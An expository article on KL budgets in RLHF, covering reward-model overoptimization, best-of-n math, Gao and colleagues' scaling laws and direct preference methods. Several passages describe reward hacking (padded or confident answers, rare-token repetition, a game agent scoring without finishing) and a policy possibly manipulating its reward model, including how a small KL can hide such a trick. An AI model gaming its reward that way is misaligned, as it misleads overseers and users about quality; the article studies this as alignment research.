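# Extending the KL budget: how far a language model can be optimized against an imperfect reward

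## The KL budget and the ten-nat limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and training pushes the language model toward higher scores. The scores only approximate what people want. Responses improve at first as the scores rise, but if training continues long enough, the responses get worse while the scores keep rising.

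Researchers often measure how far such training has gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats, between the trained model and the starting model. A training run's KL budget is the largest divergence it is allowed to reach. In April 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, that reinforcement learning had typically moved their models about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that they hoped to get much further. Their figure is an early estimate of how large a KL budget is useful.

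### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually begins with a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on human-written examples of good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains why developers then train on human preferences. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or safety have no single correct response to imitate. Choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing the ideal one. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma", while the preferred answer, from another model, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred response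 and the rejected response, but no numerical score.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the numbers. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

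Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

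over all comparisons. When the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, this loss is 0.13. When it puts the preferred response two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the next training step pulls the two scores toward the person's choice. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing and the zero point is a convention.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this recipe to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. A reward model's errors can come from noisy labels, and here the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When labelers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while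 human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt; the reference policy is the model from which it started. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) draws responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. The reward model's score is the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from it:

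$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty, averaged over the policy's own responses, is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$ for their final policies. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, it becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other. PPO only approximates this solution,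 but the size of the factor explains why errors in the score matter so much, since a point given by mistake raises a response's probability as much as a point it deserves.

### KL divergence and best-of-n

The KL divergence of a policy from its reference policy is the average, over responses that the policy gives, of the logarithm of a probability ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

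KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. A has become 1.8 times as likely, and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588. B has become a fifth as likely, and the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.609. The KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or 0.37 nats. A policy that always gave A would have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum possible from an even split between two responses. KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the 90% example gives 0.51 nats.

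Hilton and Gao point out that a KL divergence can also be read as an amount of selection. Suppose someone draws responses from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen subset, and keeps only that one. If each draw has probability $q$ of landing in the subset, every response in it becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, so its log-ratio is $\log(1/q)$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so it is also $\log(1/q)$. Keeping only the better half of responses gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, and keeping only the best hundredth gives 4.6. Ten nats corresponds to a subset that the reference policy hits about once in 22,000 draws.

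Best-of-n sampling puts selection into practice without training the policy further. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The rank $u$ of a response is the probability that a draw from the reference policy has a lower proxy reward. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of $n$ draws has a rank with density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the best of $n$ draws, $\mathbb{E}[\log u]=-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

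| n | KL divergence (nats) | Selection of equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | one response in 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | one in 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | one in 368 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | one in about 22,000 |

For large $n$, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is almost one nat below $\log n$, the divergence from keeping only the top $1/n$ of responses. Best-of-n is a looser filter because all $n$ draws miss the top $1/n$ about 37% of the time. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt, so optimizing that far requires training the policy.

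The formula is exact only when no single response has a nonzero probability, as the 2022 post states. Language models choose from discrete responses, so they never quite meet this condition. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. In their simplest example, a model produces one of two outcomes with equal probability. The divergence of its best-of-n policy never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close to the true divergence when $n^2$ times the probability of the likeliest response is far below one. At $n$ = 60,000, every response must have a probability well under one in 3.6 billion, which is plausible for a paragraph of free text but false for a one-word answer.

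Best-of-n also lets an experimenter estimate true quality at many levels of optimization from one batch of responses. If $N$ responses to one prompt are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the response at position $k$ has the highest proxy reward in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible subsets of size $n$. Weighting each response's true score by that fraction and summing the results gives an estimate of true quality under best-of-n for any $n$ up to $N$.

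### Goodhart's law and the 2022 figure

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the proxy reward is the measure that training turns into a target.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, with a weaker KL penalty each time, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. One policy in the series had a KL divergence of 250 nats. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their choices.

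To simplify the problem, Hilton and Gao assumed access to the true objective, though they acknowledged that human preferences can themselves fail to capture what matters. In the settings they had studied so far, such as summarization, they had typically reached a KL of around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to decrease. Reaching the same KL with best-of-n would take an $n$ of around 60,000. They hoped that improvements in reward modelling and reinforcement learning practice would allow much larger KLs.

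They added that "not all nats are equal". Best-of-n is a brute-force method that gets more out of each nat when the budget is small, while reinforcement learning needs less computation to reach large distances. Their example was the system in *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser. Labelers preferred its best-of-64 version, at about 3.2 nats by the formula, to the underlying model 68% of the time, but preferred a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58% of the time. Part of the difference may have nothing to do with nats, since 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one. The reward model had also learned mostly from outputs of the underlying model and of best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. Still, the comparison is a reason to treat the figure of 60,000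 only as a conversion of distance, because ten nats of best-of-n and ten nats of reinforcement learning need not improve or damage a policy equally.

The ten-nat limit is also not a constant. The final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues, trained two years before the post, ended 18.0 nats from their starting point for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14.0 for the 6.7-billion one. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. This shows that a policy well beyond ten nats can be a good one. The turning point may still be below 18 nats, because a policy can get worse after its peak and still beat the model it started from.

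In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published more systematic evidence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive for hundreds of measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The experiment treats the large model's score, called the gold reward, as the true reward. In their fitted curves, the peak KL, which is the KL divergence at which gold reward is highest, changes with the size of the smaller reward model.

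### Overoptimization, overfitting and reward hacking

Overoptimization is the regime beyond the peak, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in essentially the same way, as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly decreases true reward.

Overfitting and overoptimization look similar on a graph. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, distinguishes them by what each graph compares. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized policy can do well by the proxy even on new prompts, because it has become better at earning proxy reward. Since the fault is in the proxy, more prompts may not fix overoptimization, though they will fix overfitting.

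The two can still be connected, because a policy can exploit the errors of a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues that split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This test exposes errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not errors that both reward models share, such as a bias toward long answers. Gao and colleagues go further and treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

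Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward by exploiting an error in the proxy. Lambert's examples are verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. The term also covers cases without a learned reward model, such as an agent in a racing game that collects a high score without ever finishing the course. Gao and colleagues class the overoptimization of reward models as one kind of reward hacking, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. But a policy can hack its reward during training without being overoptimized. For example, it may pad its answers for extra proxy reward while its accuracy improves enough that gold reward still rises.

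### Moving the peak outward

Hilton and Gao's hope raises the empirical questions of what would increase the peak KL and whether true quality would rise with it. A larger peak KL does not necessarily mean higher quality. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without altering proxy or gold reward. A training method that made many such changes would reach its peak at a larger KL with no gain in gold reward. A better reward model could instead raise the gold reward achievable at 10 nats without moving the peak, and the peak KL alone would not reflect that improvement.

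Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model, not a full description of the goal. The KL budget could still be larger, since the peak in gold reward may lie at 10 nats or at 100. A harder problem is that the gold reward may not match what people want. Labelers sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted, and Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and intent as the main limitation of their experiment. With such a gap, a method could move the gold peak to a higher KL and leave the model's users no better off.

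## How true reward rises and falls as KL grows

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and fitted two curves, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning. Each curve has two coefficients that determine how far a policy can move before gold reward starts to fall.

### A model in place of the labelers

OpenAI had trained the 6-billion-parameter gold model on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. The experiment drew its prompts from the same broad mix of instructions. A policy generated pairs of responses to each prompt, and the researchers labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. They left out two proxies with under 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

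The recorded preferences contained no noise because the response with the higher gold score always won, even by a tiny margin. Human labelers would have split almost evenly on such close pairs. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier.

They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty in one set of runs and best-of-n in the other. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and they scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

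One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the responses, the best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Rewards on single prompts jump around like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

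### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. When a policy changes only slightly, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance. These two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

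The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The RLHF literature also uses $\beta$ for the weight on the KL penalty, which is a different quantity. A larger $\alpha$ makes true reward rise more steeply, and a larger $\beta$ makes the gain erode sooner. Gao and colleagues suspect that $\beta$ mostly reflects the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data.

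In terms of KL, the best-of-n law is $\alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The benefit grows with the square root of KL and the damage grows in proportion to KL, so the damage eventually exceeds the benefit. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the damage in the reinforcement learning law grows as $d\log d$, which is slower than the $d^2$ of best-of-n when $d$ is large.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which vanishes when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Squaring $d$ gives the peak KL:

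$$\mathrm{KL}^*_{\text{bon}}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*_{\text{RL}}=\exp\!\left(2\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)\right)$$

The gold reward at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-n and $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives the best-of-n maximum as $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the peak's position in $d$ and not its height.)

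Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying candidates on their data, and no theory predicted either. The best-of-n law passed a stricter test, because they chose it using data only up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted gold reward up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement learning law by fitting it to the low-KL part of each curve and checking it against the rest, but they had already used such curves to choose the formula. This law also has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot describe the very start of training. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixed the slope but made extrapolation substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of $d$ also works, but it adds a coefficient, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curve was almost logarithmic anyway.

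The reinforcement learning peak is broad. If it is at 10 nats, the formula predicts that policies at 5 and 18 nats get about 95% of the maximum gain, and that the gain doesn't return to zero until about 74 nats. This breadth may explain why the summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues were still good well beyond 10 nats. It also makes the peak hard to locate from noisy measurements.

### Moving a ten-nat peak

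For true reward to peak at 10 nats under reinforcement learning, $2(\alpha/\beta-1)$ must equal $\log 10$, so $\alpha/\beta$ must be about 2.15. For best-of-n to peak at 10 nats, its own $\alpha/\beta$ must be about 6.3. The table shows what the formulas then predict if a better reward model lowers $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$.

| Change in β | Best-of-n: peak KL | Best-of-n: peak gold reward | RL: peak KL | RL: peak gold reward |
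|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 nats | – | 10 nats | – |
| 10% lower | 12 nats | 11% higher | 16 nats | 14% higher |
| 50% lower | 40 nats | 2 times as high | 740 nats | 4.3 times as high |

The first step is modest, and most of its benefit does not require a larger KL budget. With $\beta$ 10% lower, a policy that still stops at 10 nats gets about four fifths of the extra gold reward, and continuing to 16 nats adds the rest.

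The 740-nat estimate is unreliable because the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ sits in an exponent, so small errors in the fit become large errors in the peak. A 10% error in the ratio changes a 10-nat peak by a factor of about 1.5 and a 740-nat peak by a factor of about 2.4. The estimate also assumes that the formula holds at a distance where it has never been tested in this way. The 250-nat policy of Stiennon and colleagues went only a third as far. At 740 nats, a policy would write text that is very improbable under the reference policy, and the comparisons used to train the reward model would contain almost nothing like it. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating because a more capable policy might find ways of manipulating the proxy that their models could not.

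### What changed the coefficients

Larger reward models did better. With the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. A larger reward model there made gold reward peak higher and at a larger KL, almost entirely by slowing the loss of gold reward from overoptimization. The trend was roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in size lowering $\beta$ by about the same amount. It cannot continue indefinitely, because $\beta$ would reach zero at some finite size and gold reward would then rise forever as KL grew.

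More data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean law, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addressed in 2026. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size stayed close to chance below about 2,000 comparisons. To test whether the proxies just needed more training steps, they compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000. Pure guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The four passes reached 0.684, hardly better than the 0.686 from a single pass over the same data, while the 8,000 distinct comparisons reached 0.655 and gave substantially higher gold reward. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as small ones to cross the threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be peculiar to this setup.

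Developers could compare reward models without training a policy against each if validation loss alone determined how well a model withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this at $n$ = 1,000, where proxies with similar loss tended to give similar gold reward regardless of model size and amount of training data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined a related measure, accuracy, and found only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The two results are compatible. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' 2022 study shared an architecture, a gold model and a source of data, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, in which case the number of mistakes matters most. Reward models from different sources can be wrong equally often but on different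 responses, and optimization makes some of those responses more likely than others.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. They optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

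In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty gave no protection beyond what early stopping provides. They varied the penalty's weight with both policy and proxy at 1.2 billion parameters. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, but gold reward at any given KL was the same as in a run with no penalty. Proxy reward at a given KL was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters, and they mostly kept PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. That limit also slowed the growth of KL, and it appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

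Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it through over-optimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n summaries as similar in quality at equal proxy reward, although the PPO policy was farther from the reference policy.

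### The same hump without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on recorded preferences. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the penalized RLHF objective, which ties each response's probability to its reward. Solving for the reward gives $r=\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy's own log-ratios can take the place of reward scores:

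$$z=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(z)$, the usual reward-model loss, where $z$ is the margin. Of two related methods, IPO minimizes $(z-1)^2$ and SLiC minimizes $\max(0,1-z)$. IPO therefore penalizes margins above 1 as well as below it, while DPO's loss always falls a little as the margin widens.

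In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used all three methods to train Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data. They used seven values of $\lambda$ to produce different KL budgets. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one, instead of using a gold reward.

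Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three methods. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with wide KL budgets did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept climbing. IPO reached lower KLs than the other two methods at the same $\lambda$, and its win rates fell less. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter models moved farthest from their reference policies, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately.

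In these methods, one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so making it larger also improves the reward model. Better reward models moved the peak in the 2022 experiments, so this dependence on model size is consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

The researchers also fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning law to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, which they took as support for the law. However, a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The two curves are barely distinguishable on the data near the peak, but their predictions differ by a factor of 18 for a reward model that does half the damage. Halving $\beta$ would move a 10-nat peak to 40 nats under the best-of-n formula and to 740 nats under the logarithmic reinforcement learning law.

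Overoptimization without a separate reward model needs a different explanation, because nothing scores the policy's new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the others. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data compare the first two twice, with each preferred once. Any policy that gives those two equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. It could give each 50%, or give each 1% and put the other 98% on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated environment with a single recorded preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

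Longer answers were only one of the ways the policies went wrong. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but quality still peaked and then fell, possibly by more than it did without the correction.

### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

A gold model is usually much larger than its proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this size difference recreates the gap between human preferences and reward models, since human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. But the gold model also makes errors. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer.

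The effect of the gold model's errors on the measured peak depends on whether the proxy shares them. If both models overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident raises both its proxy reward and its gold reward. This counts as improvement in the experiment, though people might see none. Gold reward would then keep rising after human approval had begun to fall, and the measured budget would be too large. Errors in the gold model alone can make the measured budget too small. For example, if the gold model scores good but unusual answers too low, gold reward can fall when people would not notice a decline.

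There is reason to worry more about shared errors. In the 2022 study, the gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so they could learn any consistent bias in those labels. Using a gold model from another developer might not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that the models' errors were substantially dependent. Different architectures and providers did not guarantee independent errors.

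Stiennon and colleagues had already observed the rise and fall with human labelers in 2020, so it does not depend on gold models. They applied best-of-n, with $n$ up to 2,048, to several reward models and to ROUGE, an automatic score of word overlap between a summary and a reference text. Quality, as judged by labelers, peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level when summaries were optimized for ROUGE than when they were optimized for any of the reward models. As in the synthetic experiments, a worse proxy allowed less useful optimization.

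*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a simulator for testing methods of learning from feedback, examined artificial judges more directly. It trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, best-of-n and a related method that fine-tunes on the best-of-n winners. It did this three times, with preferences from crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. It also flipped a random quarter of the pool's training labels. Each kind of annotator then evaluated the models trained on its preferences.

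With human preferences, win rates rose with proxy reward up to a point and then fell. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates did not fall, so an experimenter who relied on it would have concluded that optimization could safely continue much longer. The single annotator also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO. In human evaluations, PPO did better, winning 55% of comparisons with a fixed reference model, while best-of-1,024 won 51%.

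Measuring agreement with people did not reveal the problem, because the single GPT-4 annotator matched the majority of three human annotators roughly 65% of the time, about as often as another human did. But GPT-4 was more consistent than people were. The average disagreement between a held-out judgement and the majority of three others was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for people. The developers suggest that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit sooner.

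On that account, the 2022 experiments left out one source of overoptimization, since their labels had no noise. True reward still peaked clearly, because the proxies were smaller than the gold model and had limited data. Adding human noise would probably make the peaks occur at a lower KL, as would removing the errors that the gold and proxy models shared. This suggests that the synthetic KL budgets are too large, but not by how many nats. *AlpacaFarm* does not give the size of the correction either, because it plots win rate against proxy reward rather than KL.

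Later gold models are larger, but the difficulty remains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They caution that this figure applies to stories written by people and does not show that the evaluator agrees with people on the output of an optimized policy. When they repeated part of the evaluation with a different learned judge, the result was inconclusive.

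The human evidence therefore supports the general shape of the curves and the advantage of better proxies, but not any particular number of nats, because none of these studies fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to human judgements. A ratio between two proxies tested under the same gold model probably carries over to real training more reliably than the peak KL of either.

### The 2022 list of open work

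Gao and colleagues left validating their synthetic setting to future work, and gave correlation between reward models as one possible reason it might not be valid. They also called for tests in other environments. All the experiments in the paper used InstructGPT's prompts, although they had seen visually similar curves with *WebGPT*. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model, still listed tests with human preferences and with policy training as future work.

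Several open questions concerned the laws themselves. Proxy reward was harder to predict than gold reward, and no formula fitted it satisfactorily. Measuring the effect of policy size would require more than two policies. The paper also derived a formula for repeated rounds of preference collection and training, but experiments were still needed to check its assumptions, chiefly that the coefficients stay constant from round to round.

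"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also calls for a systematic search for reward models that withstand more optimization, and for studies of methods other than PPO and best-of-n, such as variants of beam search and other reinforcement learning algorithms. It also raises the concern that a policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. The models of 2022 were too weak to do this, but the paper suggests that the behavior might appear abruptly and break the trends it reports.

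## What a nat of KL measures and what it misses

In OpenAI's 2022 post, Hilton and Gao used KL divergence to measure how much optimization a policy has undergone. This works well for selection, where a stricter filter always increases the divergence, but training can also add nats through changes unrelated to reward. Later that year, Gao and colleagues advised against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it gave clean trends within any one method.

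### Large moves that change nothing, and small ones that matter

Suppose a long response contains 100 independent choices of wording, such as "but" or "however", and the reference policy picks each option half the time. Training then makes the policy pick the same option every time. Each fixed choice adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL, for a total of 69 nats. This is about seven times the useful budget according to the 2022 figure, even though the quality of the responses hasn't changed.

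Now suppose that a certain behaviour appears in one response in a million, and training raises it to one in a hundred while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.092-0.010=0.082$$

The behaviour has become 10,000 times as common, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than 1% of a 10-nat budget. The divergence is so small because it weights each log-ratio by how often the trained policy gives the response, which is still only 1% of the time. If the behaviour is a trick that fools the reward model, a 10-nat limit gives little protection, since the policy could use the trick in about three quarters of its responses without exceeding it. Researchers also usually average KL divergence over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. A policy that moves 8 nats on one prompt in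 a hundred, and not at all on the rest, has an average of 0.08 nats.

### The most that a budget can buy

Even with a perfect reward model, quality can't keep rising in proportion to KL. Suppose the true reward $R$ has a Gaussian distribution over the reference policy's responses, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then any policy within $K$ nats of the reference has a mean reward of at most $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof and traces the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 work on selection bias in data analysis.

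The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

To see why, multiply each reference probability by $e^f$ and rescale the results to sum to one. The KL divergence of $\pi$ from this reweighted policy equals the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, and a KL divergence is never negative. Next, set $f=t(R-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. For a Gaussian reward the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so dividing by $t$ gives

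$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mu\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The bound holds for every $t$, and it is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where both terms equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$. Their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The ceiling is 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats and 8.9 at 40, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the ceiling. This limits the gain from the much larger KLs that Hilton and Gao hope for, even if reward models became flawless. The ceiling also depends on $\sigma$, the spread in quality of the reference policy's responses. If those responses are all about equally good, optimization can gain little at any KL.

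The Gaussian assumption is hard to check far from the mean. The reference policy would exceed 8.9 standard deviations less than once in $10^{18}$ draws, so nobody can sample enough responses to test the assumption there. The ceiling is different for a reward that only marks answers right or wrong. If the reference policy answers a question correctly with probability $q$, a policy can answer it correctly every time with a KL of $\log(1/q)$ nats, and more KL cannot increase the reward. Ten nats would be enough for any question that the reference policy gets right at least once in 22,000 tries.

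### Why reinforcement learning spends more

Best-of-n gains nearly as much reward as any policy can at the same KL divergence. With a perfect Gaussian reward, best-of-60,000 would gain about 4.3 standard deviations, and the ceiling is 4.5. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports a similar result for win rates. The best of $n$ responses beats a single reference response with probability $n/(n+1)$, as scored by the reward used for selection, and no policy at the same KL divergence can raise that win rate by as much as one percentage point. For example, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats.

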